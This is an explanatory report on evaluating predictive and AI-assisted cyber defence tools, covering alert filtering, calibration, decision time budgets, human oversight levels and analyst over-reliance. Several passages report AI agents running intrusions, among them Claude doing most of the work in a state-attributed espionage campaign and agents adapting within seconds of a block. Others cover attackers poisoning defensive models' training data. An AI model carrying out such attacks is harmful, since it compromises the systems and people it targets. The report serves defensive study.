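Analysts who read only the filtered queue cannot measure what the filter wrongly discards, and the problem gets worse with time because the software learns from their decisions. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), which compares methods of sorting alerts on 74,909 events from a working system, notes that alerts are labelled only after an analyst reviews them. Nobody reviews the discarded alerts, so the two missed attacks never get a label and the next version of the filter cannot learn from them.

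Labels from analysts also carry over the analysts' mistakes. Shearer and colleagues counted an alert as real if it had led to an incident report. If staff overlooked an attack during the training month, the software would have learned to treat it as harmless, and the test would have counted removing its alert as a success. The same caution applies to AACT, a system by Turcotte and colleagues that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) lists it among systems that report few false negatives, but analysts' past judgements may be the only standard for that count.

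Analysts can check for wrongly discarded alerts directly by reading a random sample of what the filter discards. On the invented example day, the filter discards about 9,880 alerts, two of them real. If analysts read 100 of these at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding a real one. If they did this every day, they would need about five months to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one, and the extra reading would nearly double their work.

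Analysts can better estimate how many attacks a filter misses by sampling more heavily from the discarded alerts most likely to be real. Most filters give each alert a score and discard those below a threshold. Suppose a filter discards 9,880 alerts a day, two of them real, and one of those two is among the 500 with the highest scores. If analysts read 100 of those 500 at random, they will find the real one about one day in five, or six times a month. Because they read only a fifth of the group, they multiply by five and estimate that the filter missed about 30 real alerts there, or one a day. They still need a small random sample from the other 9,380, because an attack unlike anything in the training data may get a very low score.

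Another check uses a red team, staff who play the part of an attacker. The team carries out a known number of intrusion steps that normally raise alerts, say, 50, and the centre counts how many of those alerts reach an analyst. This takes a few days instead of months, but it covers only the kinds of attack the red team thought of, so a centre would want both methods.

Analysts can use what they find to correct the labels and retrain the filter. After Kenneth Yu and Nandi Leslie presented a lightweight detector for mobile devices at Sibiu, the committee recommended routinely investigating labelling errors, reassessing false positives and false negatives, and relabelling them.

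Human reviewers also miss real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect from a model, not from observing analysts. Before review, the modelled system detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 14.3 per cent of harmless events. If analysts who recognise 90 per cent of real attacks then review every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7 per cent, but detection falls to 88.5 per cent. The drop in detection follows directly from the assumed 90 per cent, so the result only shows what would happen if analysts were that accurate. A centre could measure its own analysts' accuracy by giving them some alerts whose answers it already knows.

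### What "80 per cent accurate" could mean

At Sibiu, the organisers asked a working group what would follow from prediction software that was more than 80 per cent accurate. McCallam and colleagues record that the group was unsure whether this meant predicting 80 per cent of events or alerting analysts correctly 80 per cent of the time. These are very different tools. Suppose 50 attacks strike a command's networks in a month. A tool that predicts 80 per cent of events would catch 40 of them but could also raise hundreds of false alarms, while a tool whose alerts are correct 80 per cent of the time could still miss most of the attacks.

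| Meaning of "80 per cent" | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| 40 of the 50 attacks had a warning | The tool may have issued 4,000 warnings to achieve this |
| 8 of the tool's 10 warnings were right | 42 attacks had no warning |
| 80 per cent of all judgements were right | A tool that never warned could score higher |
| Events given a probability of 80 per cent happened 80 per cent of the time | The tool may give most attacks a much lower probability |

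The first row describes the detection rate, also called recall, and the second describes precision. A commander with two teams to send out cares mostly about precision, while one who must stop every attack on a particular system cares more about recall.

Another working group asked how to define a successful prediction. It wanted every prediction to include a time, and compared the problem with earthquakes, where a warning for next week and a warning for next year have very different uses. Without a deadline, a warning that someone will attack the convoy server can never be proved false, because the attack could still come later. To score predictions, staff need to record the event, machine, deadline and probability before the outcome is known. They also need to agree in advance how to count near misses. If the intruder breaks into the backup server instead, the warning was right about the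 danger but wrong about the machine, and staff who decide afterwards how to count it will tend to favour the tool or themselves.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A predictive tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives a hundred predictions a 70 per cent probability, about seventy should come true. An analyst can test this by grouping past forecasts by probability and counting how many in each group came true.

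The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. The table compares three invented tools on the same 20 situations, 14 of which end in an attack.

| Tool | Forecasts | Brier score |
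|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 every time | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 for ten situations, 9 of which end in an attack; 0.5 for the other ten, 5 of which do | 0.17 |
| C | 0.9 every time | 0.25 |

For tool A, 14 squared errors of 0.09 and 6 of 0.49 add up to 4.2, and dividing by 20 gives 0.21. Tool C is overconfident, and each of its six misses adds 0.81 to its total. Tools A and B are both calibrated, but B separates the more dangerous situations from the rest, so an analyst with time to investigate only ten situations would choose B.

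When real attacks are rare, the Brier score, where lower is better, can make a tool look more accurate than it is. If 20 alerts in 10,000 are real, a tool that gives every alert a probability of zero scores 0.002, even though it misses every real one. Analysts should therefore compare a tool with a simple forecast that gives every alert the base rate, which here scores just under 0.002. A tool that scores 0.0015 has a score about a quarter lower than that forecast.

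A tool can also be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose its developers tested it on data in which half the situations were attacks, and its 70 per cent forecasts came true 70 per cent of the time. On a base where one situation in 500 is an attack, the same evidence supports a probability of only about 0.5 per cent. (Evidence that raises even odds to 7 to 3 multiplies the odds by about 2.3, which turns 1 to 499 into about 1 to 214.) Unless the developers adjusted for the difference, the sergeant's screen would still show 70 per cent.

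A single base seldom receives enough warnings to test a tool's calibration on its own. If it receives ten 70 per cent warnings in a month and five come true, the tool may still be well calibrated, since a calibrated tool would get five or fewer right about one month in seven. If only fifty of a hundred such warnings come true, the tool is almost certainly overconfident. A tier-two centre could collect a hundred warnings sooner by pooling those from its local networks.

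Calibration matters because whether an alert is worth investigating depends on the probability that it is a real attack. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) takes into account that a missed attack and a needless investigation do different amounts of harm. If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a needless investigation, and investigating would stop the attack, analysts should investigate whenever the probability is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. An alert in the unfiltered queue, at 0.2 per cent, is below that threshold, while one in the filtered queue, at 15 per cent, is well above it.

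A more disruptive response needs a higher probability to justify it. If needlessly disconnecting the convoy server does half as much harm as a successful attack on it, the operator should disconnect it only when the probability of an attack is above one in three. A 10 per cent forecast would then justify an investigation but not disconnection. If the tool shows 70 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, the operator disconnects a server that should have stayed up.

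### When a correct warning looks false

A warning that leads to better defences may prevent the attack and then look false, which is known as the paradox of prediction. Suppose the sergeant believes the warning, the operator resets the stolen passwords, and the intruder leaves without touching the convoy server. The warning is then logged as a prediction that did not come true.

McCallam and colleagues describe how members of the NATO group considered countermoves that would hold an attacker permanently at reconnaissance, the stage of looking around before doing harm. If the countermoves worked, the group would count that as success, but every prediction of a later stage would turn out wrong.

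Acting on warnings can greatly distort a tool's apparent accuracy. In an invented record, a tool issues 50 warnings, each giving a 70 per cent chance of attack. Operators act on 40 of them, and an attack follows in four cases. They do nothing about the other ten, and an attack follows in six. Ten of the 50 warnings, or 20 per cent, came true, so the tool looks far too confident. Among the ten warnings that nobody acted on, 60 per cent came true, which is close to the forecast.

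The simplest remedy is to score only the warnings that nobody acted on, as long as staff record every response and its time. These warnings are a biased sample, though. Operators act on the warnings that seem most convincing, so the ones they leave are probably weaker than average. Operators may also have been too busy to act because several attacks were under way.

Traces of an attempt can help an analyst judge a prediction after the operator has acted on it. If the operator resets a password but keeps watching for the old one, a failed login with it shows that the intruder tried the predicted route, so the prediction was right and the defence worked. An intruder who notices the reset and leaves makes no such attempt, so a lack of traces does not prove the prediction wrong.

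Staff can also score the tool's forecasts of what the intruder will do between the warning and the response. If the tool forecasts that the intruder will look up the server's address and then log in, the lookup can happen before anyone intervenes. For low-risk warnings, such as a predicted scan of an unimportant machine, a centre could decide at random whether to act at once or to watch, and then compare the two groups of warnings, though no commander would allow this for a convoy server.

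In serious cases, an analyst can use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the response. One Sibiu working group argued that anyone making predictions needs a model to evaluate both the prediction and the effect of the response. The analyst can run a simulated intruder against the same network twice, once with the password reset and once without. The result depends on how well the simulated intruder imitates a real one, and the group considered models of networks much more advanced than models of adversaries.

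The same uncertainty can make a tool look more accurate than it is. When an operator disconnects a server and no attack comes, staff may credit the warning with preventing an attack that nobody had planned. Unless they look for traces of hostile activity, they can mistake a false warning for a success as easily as they can mistake a good warning for a failure.

### Changing attackers and false data

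A tool's past record also goes out of date. As attackers change their methods, a model's training data can become less like current activity, which specialists call drift. The Sibiu group that questioned the 80 per cent figure thought attackers could adapt faster than the software could learn, which put in doubt how long any model would stay accurate. The defended network changes too. When a unit deploys abroad, its staff log in from new places at new hours, and harmless behaviour starts to look hostile.

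For filters that screen alerts before analysts see them, Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting how performance falls over time. A single average can hide the fall. If the share of real alerts a filter loses rises steadily from 2 per cent in its first month to 18 per cent in its fourth, the average loss is 10 per cent. An analyst using the filter in the fifth month would want the monthly figures, which show that losses are rising.

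Drift can be hard to see from the queue. Suppose the number of real alerts reaching analysts at the invented centre drops from 18 a day to nine. Attackers may have become less active, so that ten real alerts arrive and the filter discards one. Or attackers may have changed their methods, so that 20 still arrive but the filter discards 11. Analysts would see the same queue in both cases, but they could tell the cases apart by checking the sample of discarded alerts.

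The Sibiu working group warned that an attacker can also feed false data to the tool. False data in the records from which the software learns cause errors that last until somebody retrains it on clean data, while false data added to the live feed during an intrusion distort only the current forecasts. The group thought that a flood of false positives, for example, could disrupt the thresholds on which the software relies and produce meaningless recommendations.

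Staff can limit the damage an intruder does by tampering with training data if they control who may change the data and keep an older copy of the model for comparison. If the two versions suddenly disagree while the network has not changed, staff should examine the data added since the older copy was made. Drift can also make the versions disagree, so the comparison shows a need to investigate but does not identify the cause. Only data from a source the intruder could not reach will distinguish tampering from drift.

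### Checking one prediction

A tool's record describes its warnings in general, so an analyst still has to judge each one. She can check the warning's source data and age, consider alternative explanations, and look at independent evidence. Analysts with heavy workloads often rely on the tool's severity score instead, according to research that Ndichu and colleagues cite.

The analyst starts with the events behind the forecast. The password theft was detected on the laptop, and she can open that record. She also needs to know what data the tool did not receive. In six of the 65 real alerts in the 2026 test of a language model, the attack was not among the 25 events the model received, so the model could not have recognised it. If the convoy server has stopped sending logs, a forecast about it rests on the laptop alone. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* notes that some of the detectors that may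 score best in benchmarks are too opaque for analysts to question. Such a tool would give her a number but no source data to check.

The forecast also goes out of date as time passes. The tool gave a 70 per cent chance of an attack within 40 minutes. Suppose the danger was spread evenly over that time and 25 minutes have passed without an attack. The chance of an attack in the remaining 15 minutes is now about 47 per cent (0.26 ÷ 0.56). If the screen still shows 70 per cent, nobody has updated the forecast. The analyst should check the time of the last event the tool used and the date when somebody last updated the model and its map of the network. The Sibiu group similarly warned that other events may overtake a prediction if too much time passes.

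The prediction could be wrong in two ways. The intruder may have another target. If the tool gives the backup server a 20 per cent chance of being the target, the operator has a reason to protect it too. Or there may be no intruder, and the supply base's own security staff could be running an authorised test, which would also copy passwords from the laptop's memory. The sergeant can ask what she would expect to see in each case. A test would be on somebody's schedule, and the testers would probably stop before touching a live convoy system.

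Independent evidence does the most to change a probability. If one in 500 alerts of a certain kind is hostile, a sign that is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless activity raises the probability of an attack from 0.2 per cent to about 2 per cent. A second sign of the same strength, from an unrelated source, raises it to about 17 per cent. But if the second sign is another tool's reading of the same log, the probability stays at about 2 per cent, so two tools that agree on the sergeant's screen may amount to one piece of evidence.

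The server's login record and the firewall between the laptop and the server would both count as separate sources. The quickest may be a telephone call to the duty technician at the supply base, who can say whether anyone should be using that laptop at two in the morning. An intruder who controls the network can alter logs but would find it hard to fake the technician's answer. The call might take three of the sergeant's forty minutes.

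## What can a person still decide when prediction and response run at machine speed?

After calling the supply base, the sergeant still has to finish her review, reach the duty commander and explain why a server should go offline before dawn. Meanwhile, the intruder's software may be sending several commands a second. How much she can still decide depends on which parts of the work the tool does without her and how long the rest takes.

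### Levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes this division of labour using four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Its scale for choosing and carrying out actions runs from 1, where the person does everything unaided, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. The table applies the middle of the scale to the convoy server.

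| Level | What the computer does | At the convoy server |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists disconnecting, resetting passwords and watching |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends disconnecting |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | Disconnects once the commander agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Disconnects in ten minutes unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | Disconnects and notifies the sergeant |
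| 8 | Acts and informs a person only if asked | Disconnects and leaves an entry in a log |

A human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. At level 8 and above, the person may learn of an action too late to intervene.

The sergeant's tool is at level 4 for choosing a response, but the earlier functions are much more automated. Software collects the logs, discards most of the alerts and calculates the 70 per cent. Analysts see a discarded alert only if they look for it, which is close to level 8. So although the sergeant decides what happens to the server, she has very little control over which warnings reach her.

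Parasuraman and his co-authors thought designers could heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information if the software was reliable. They advised against high levels of automation for choosing an action when a mistake would have serious consequences, because people who only watch the system lose track of the situation, grow complacent and forget their skills. They made an exception for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond. Much of the argument about automated cyber defence is over how often that exception applies.

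### The time budget of a decision

A response prevents the predicted step only if

waiting + review + approval + execution ≤ lead time

Suppose a tool predicts that an intruder will reach a base's personnel server in 30 minutes. The warning spends 12 minutes in the queue, the analyst's review takes 10, and finding and persuading the commander takes 15. Approval comes after 37 minutes, seven minutes too late. The operator then needs three minutes to disconnect the server, so the response is ten minutes late. The table shows what different changes would achieve.

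| Change | Minutes until the server is offline | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 10 + 15 + 3 = 40 | −10 |
| Urgent warnings go to the front of the queue | 2 + 10 + 15 + 3 = 30 | 0 |
| The commander joins when the review starts | 12 + 15 + 3 = 30 | 0 |
| Both of these | 2 + 15 + 3 = 20 | 10 |
| The analyst may order the disconnection | 12 + 10 + 3 = 25 | 5 |
| Software acts at minute 25 unless someone objects | 25 + 3 = 28 | 2 |
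| The commander has authorised the action in advance | 3 | 27 |

Faster queues and earlier calls have few drawbacks and leave the commander in charge. Letting the analyst decide shortens the chain of command, but she may not know what the server is for.

Under approval by exception, the software acts at minute 25 unless someone objects. The analyst finishes her review at minute 22, which leaves her three minutes to object. On a busy night the warning might wait 20 minutes instead of 12, and her review would then end at minute 30, five minutes after the software began to act. The unit would then be working at level 7, although its written procedure would still describe level 6.

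Pre-authorisation lets the commander decide earlier and more calmly. It suits actions that staff can reverse, such as locking one account for half an hour. Whether an action is reversible depends on the mission as well as the machine, since an operator can reconnect a server in minutes but cannot recall a convoy that left without its schedule. A needless disconnection does little harm at midnight but a great deal an hour before departure, so the probability of an attack needed to justify one rises during the night. The commander might therefore authorise the software to act alone until four in the morning and require a call after that.

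A commander can also decline to act, because the outage would do more harm than the attack or because too little time remains to stop the attack. In the second case, staff can use the remaining minutes to copy the data and prepare the backup server. Waiting can also be the better tactic. Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen (2024) point out in *Using Wargaming to Model Cyber Defense Decision-Making* that intruders expect defenders to find them eventually. If a hasty response removes only part of their access, they may lie low, making the rest harder to remove.

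These calculations assume that the step comes at minute 30. A forecast that it will come within 30 minutes can leave much less time to respond. If the attack is equally likely at any time in that period, a 25-minute response prevents only the attacks that would have come in the last five minutes, or one in six, while a three-minute response prevents nine in ten.

AI assistance could shorten the review, but checking its work also takes time. Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time an investigation takes by hand by the time it takes with AI, including the software's running time, the analyst's checks, switching between tools and any remaining work. If a ten-minute review becomes half a minute of computing, four minutes of checking, one of switching and three of remaining work, the ratio is 10 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.2. With seven minutes of checking, it falls to about 0.9, which means the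 assistant has slowed the analyst down. Ndichu and colleagues also cite a Microsoft trial of its own security assistant, in which 149 novice analysts worked about 26 per cent faster. That would take two to three minutes off the review, well short of the missing ten.

### How fast intrusions move

Breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine, limits how much warning any forecast of that move can give. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest case took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, measured an average of 34 minutes for the same year, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Each company used its own cases, but the two averages are fairly close.

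A tool that issued its forecast at the moment of entry would therefore have given defenders about half an hour, on average, before the intruder moved. The 40-minute chain in the example would have finished about ten minutes too late. Under an older industry rule, defenders have one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to contain it, or 71 in total.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) tells public bodies that this makes human-speed triage obsolete, but the figure doesn't measure how quickly anyone moves through a network. The hand-over is fast because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access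 in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of the year's investigations.

Many of the intruders that worry armed forces work slowly. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that carried out those investigations, found that the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. Commanders usually have time to approve a response to such intruders, but noticing them is difficult.

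State espionage can also be fast, now that AI can do most of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second.

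*Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises several companies' reports of automated attacks in 2026. In a campaign against Argentine health organisations, one AI agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. The agent changed its tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had taken five password hashes from the server that controls the network's accounts. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, compared with a few dozen an hour for a person. Amazon recorded an agent completing an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes 42 seconds.

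The same article describes a case in which the defenders' own process caused most of the delay. In September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown weaknesses to enter a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Staff detected the intrusion in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more to contain the attack. Even a perfect forecast 30 minutes ahead would have made little difference, because the organisation needed more than a day to act.

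Speed can also make attackers easier to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports findings from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers' AI agents can leave telltale bursts of activity, and that many succeed through basic security gaps. Defenders can close those gaps before an attack, without using any of the time available to respond.

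### Moving people from in the loop to on the loop

Robert Bonneau's 2017 proposal to put analysts on the loop gives little support for having them supervise automated responses to forecasts. McCallam and colleagues record the committee's view that his paper was not about prediction, and his example was a drone that kept losing its radio link until engineers switched to a protocol that needed less bandwidth.

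Time is the main limit on what a person can still decide. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US defence contractor, argues that waiting for manual approval lets attackers spread. It wants software to isolate machines, block traffic and revoke access automatically within thresholds that leaders set beforehand, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* (2026). Booz Allen sells cyber defence services, but its commercial interest doesn't affect how long manual approval takes or how fast attackers spread.

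Armed forces have a further reason to automate responses. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) note in *Automated Cyber Defence* that defenders sometimes cannot reach a system because its communications are unreliable or an adversary has cut them. If a ship has no satellite link, nobody ashore can approve a response, and the choice may be between software and a sailor with little training in network defence.

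Supervision may also be a better use of a person than approving one action after another. Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) make this argument about autonomous weapons in *War Elephants*. They want trained operators to watch for patterns in how AI systems behave, as handlers once watched war elephants, while the systems act at machine speed. In cyber defence, an operator who knows that the software normally isolates three machines a night could suspend it when it isolates 40 in ten minutes, without judging any of the 40 cases.

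The strongest objection to letting software act alone is the number of false warnings. At level 7, the account-monitoring tool in the earlier example would lock 500 harmless accounts every day, and users would soon demand that it be switched off. Supporters reply that software should act alone only on its most confident forecasts. That works if its confidence is calibrated on the network it defends, but few units have enough recorded cases to check this.

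Attackers can also exploit an automatic defence. An intruder who learns that the tool disconnects any server threatened by a stolen password can use such a password to take the convoy server offline. Commanders can limit how many machines the software may isolate and list the servers it may not isolate without a person's approval. But that list would contain the servers attackers most want to reach, so waiting for approval would still slow the response where speed matters most.

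A person on the loop may also be no faster than a person in it. If the notice of an automatic disconnection goes unread for 12 minutes and the review takes 10, a wrongly disconnected server stays offline for 22 minutes before anyone decides to restore it. The software could end each disconnection after 20 minutes unless someone extends it, though an intruder might wait for the server to reconnect.

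Keeping a person in the loop also has a weakness, because under time pressure a commander may approve whatever the screen recommends. If nobody answers, the server stays connected even though no one decided that it should. Both arrangements need a rule for what happens when nobody answers. The better rule depends mainly on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether staff could undo it. Acting without an answer is usually the safer default for a single user's account, but often not for a server that a mission depends on.

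### What surveys and exercises show

In their May 2026 survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues conclude that research does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical operations. Only nine of the 87 core studies they reviewed used real alert data from a working centre or observed a tool in use. Another 65 used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and the remaining 13 used limited or synthetic data. Almost all the studies tested software in a single environment, and few tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

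Wrongly disconnecting a server does more harm than wrongly sorting an alert, so the conclusion probably applies more strongly to automated responses to predictions. The survey doesn't show that people decide better than software, because few of its studies gave analysts and software the same live test. A centre that takes 19 hours to respond may do worse than imperfect software.

Sarjakivi and colleagues studied how people make such decisions in a military setting. In 2023 they observed Finland's team at the Locked Shields exercise, with access to all its voice traffic. They found that the leader followed the planned operation while also handling surprises, mostly caused by the attackers, which required deep technical knowledge.

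The Finnish team gained speed by delegating. Each squad had full responsibility for one sector of the network and could act there without asking, as long as it used the agreed tools and procedures. A small central group worked out what the attackers might do next and warned the leaders, who moved people in advance. These human predictions gave the team time to prepare without any automatic response. The evidence comes from one well-prepared team whose decisions were not timed, so it cannot show how much time delegation saved.

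The three researchers then asked 17 experts from seven countries to assess their model, and published the results in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Defensive Cyber Operations Decision-Making Model* (2025). Eight of the experts were serving officers and another eight had other military experience. When asked which of a leader's decisions are most critical, nine experts named setting priorities among the defended systems, nine named allocating people, and nine named choosing a response. Five named judging when an action needs a higher mandate.

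The experts saw AI mainly as a way to prepare decisions. Ten mentioned reporting and sharing information, ten mentioned combining and displaying data, and eight mentioned recommending courses of action. These uses correspond to levels 2 to 4 on the scale. The experts expected AI to save time, but nobody measured whether it did. Sarjakivi and colleagues leave that to later research.

The experts also disagreed about planning. Eight wanted it to be more thorough, to reduce surprises, while three thought defensive operations leave too little time for it. Five said that Locked Shields does not reflect real operations well. Teams in the exercise work without the system owners and have an unusually wide mandate, which even lets them leave a region without electricity for long periods. The exercise therefore removes much of the approval time that makes the chain in the example too slow, and teams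 that decide quickly in it may decide far more slowly in real operations.

### What armed forces use and what their rules require

Armed forces seldom publish which responses their software may take alone, so the public record probably understates what they use. The automation they have described mostly follows fixed rules. The US Defense Department's Comply-to-Connect programme, for example, checks devices that join its networks and can restrict those that fail. In 2024 Army Cyber Command piloted Panoptic Junction, AI software that monitors networks for unusual activity and passes its findings to analysts. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded research into software agents that defend and repair military systems by themselves. No armed force appears to have publicly described a tool that disconnects a mission system based on its own forecast.

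The best-known US rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to such a tool. The directive, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but it expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts those used exclusively for military purposes.

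Broader principles do apply. The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI (2020) make personnel responsible for developing and using it, and require that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's principles (2021) call for clear human responsibility, traceable decisions and the ability to disengage a system. Britain's policy (2022) requires defined means of human control throughout a system's life. None of these requires a person to approve every action, so software at level 7 could comply if somebody had set its limits and could stop it. Compliance would be hard to defend at level 8, because operators could not stop errors they had not been told about.

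US military doctrine sets a firmer limit at the edge of the defended network, separating internal defensive measures, such as disconnecting one's own server, from response actions on somebody else's network. Response actions can affect other states and need authority from much higher up. A duty commander can therefore pre-authorise action on the convoy server but not on the foreign machine the intruder is operating from, however high the confidence in the forecast.

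### Who answers for a wrong prediction

If the commander approves the disconnection and the convoy leaves late, but no attack was coming, the commander is accountable for the decision. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do, and NATO's principles do not allow responsibility to be assigned to software. The analyst is accountable for how carefully she judged the evidence, and the operator for carrying out the order correctly.

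A decision based on a 70 per cent forecast can be sound even if the forecast does not come true. An inquiry has to ask what the commander knew, how long he had and what harm the alternatives would have done. If he had 20 seconds and a screen that showed only a number, much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the procedure and accepted the tool.

Under pre-authorisation, nobody approves individual actions, so accountability falls on the officer who set the limits, including the rule for what happens when nobody answers. Feldman and colleagues point to an old legal principle that an owner who knows an animal is dangerous is liable for the harm it does. By the same reasoning, a command that has seen its tool issue overconfident forecasts for months has a weak excuse when a response to one of them stops a convoy.

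Investigators cannot settle any of this afterwards without records. Ndichu and colleagues call for logs that nobody can alter, decision records that investigators can read, and limits on automation that the system enforces. For the convoy server, the record would need to include the forecast and its time, the software version, the evidence on the sergeant's screen, and the minute the commander gave approval.

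## Do analysts rely on predictions when they should?

The log records an approval the same way whether the staff checked the forecast and agreed with it or accepted it because the tool is usually right. Researchers call accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect AI advice and to act on the difference. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a sergeant may say that she distrusts the tool and still follow it on a night shift.

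The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An operator who disconnects a healthy server because the tool recommended it makes an error of commission. A team that ignores the backup server because the tool gave no warning about it makes an error of omission.

People also sometimes rely too little on predictions, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

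### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no forecast in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. An analyst reviews every forecast.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (80 cases) | 78 | 2 |
| Tool is wrong (20 cases) | 14 | 6 |

The analyst and the tool together reach 84 correct decisions (78 + 6), four more than the tool alone. But she accepted 14 of the tool's 20 errors, an over-reliance rate of 70 per cent. She rejected 2 of its 80 correct predictions, an under-reliance rate of 2.5 per cent.

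A second analyst accepts 68 of the 80 right forecasts and four of the 20 wrong ones. He also makes 84 correct decisions (68 + 16), with 20 per cent over-reliance and 15 per cent under-reliance. If all 100 forecasts were all-clears, the first analyst would miss 14 attacks and carry out two needless investigations, while the second would miss four attacks and carry out 12. Most commanders would prefer the second analyst, though both are equally accurate.

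The 70 per cent may still overstate the tool's influence, because the analyst might have made some of the same mistakes alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accounts for this by asking for the person's own judgement first and counting only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Suppose the first analyst would have made the same mistake as the tool in eight of the 20 cases. She disagreed with it in the other 12 and gave up her correct answer in six of those, so her over-reliance by this measure is 50 per cent.

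Kahn and her co-authors used a similar method with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then usually received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed and the civilians in 9 per cent, but these figures include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

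The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. That figure seems too high, because they counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, including people who may already have agreed with it. They do not appear to have left those people out, since the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice.

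The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, a sensible response that the civilians did not show. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets could check the advice against a picture, which the sergeant cannot do with a forecast. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

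### Why people stop checking

Security analysts see very few real attacks, so they learn from experience that most alerts are harmless, and an analyst who closed every alert unread would almost always be right. At ten minutes an alert, an analyst reviews 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 0.2 per cent are real, as in the unfiltered queue described earlier, she meets a real one about every ten shifts. At the 0.01 per cent that Ndichu and colleagues cite, she meets one in about 208 shifts, or roughly a working year.

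Analysts develop alert fatigue when false alarms lead them to disregard warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises automation research that attributes under-reliance largely to false alarms. In interviews reviewed in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, security analysts also reported that alerts vary in quality and come with too little context. Fatigue can also produce over-reliance, because a tired analyst has good reason to welcome software that closes alerts for her. She may then ignore the tool's warnings and accept its judgement that other alerts are harmless, all in the same shift.

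Researchers disagree about how much harm false alarms do. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found they had no significant effect on the operation of the centre it examined. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a false alarm. Some researchers don't count an alarm set off by a scheduled security scan, because the detector has worked as intended.

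The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among medical pathologists, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

People have little reason to check a tool that is nearly always right. If 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong and an analyst reviews 30 in a shift, about 55 per cent of shifts will contain no errors to find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

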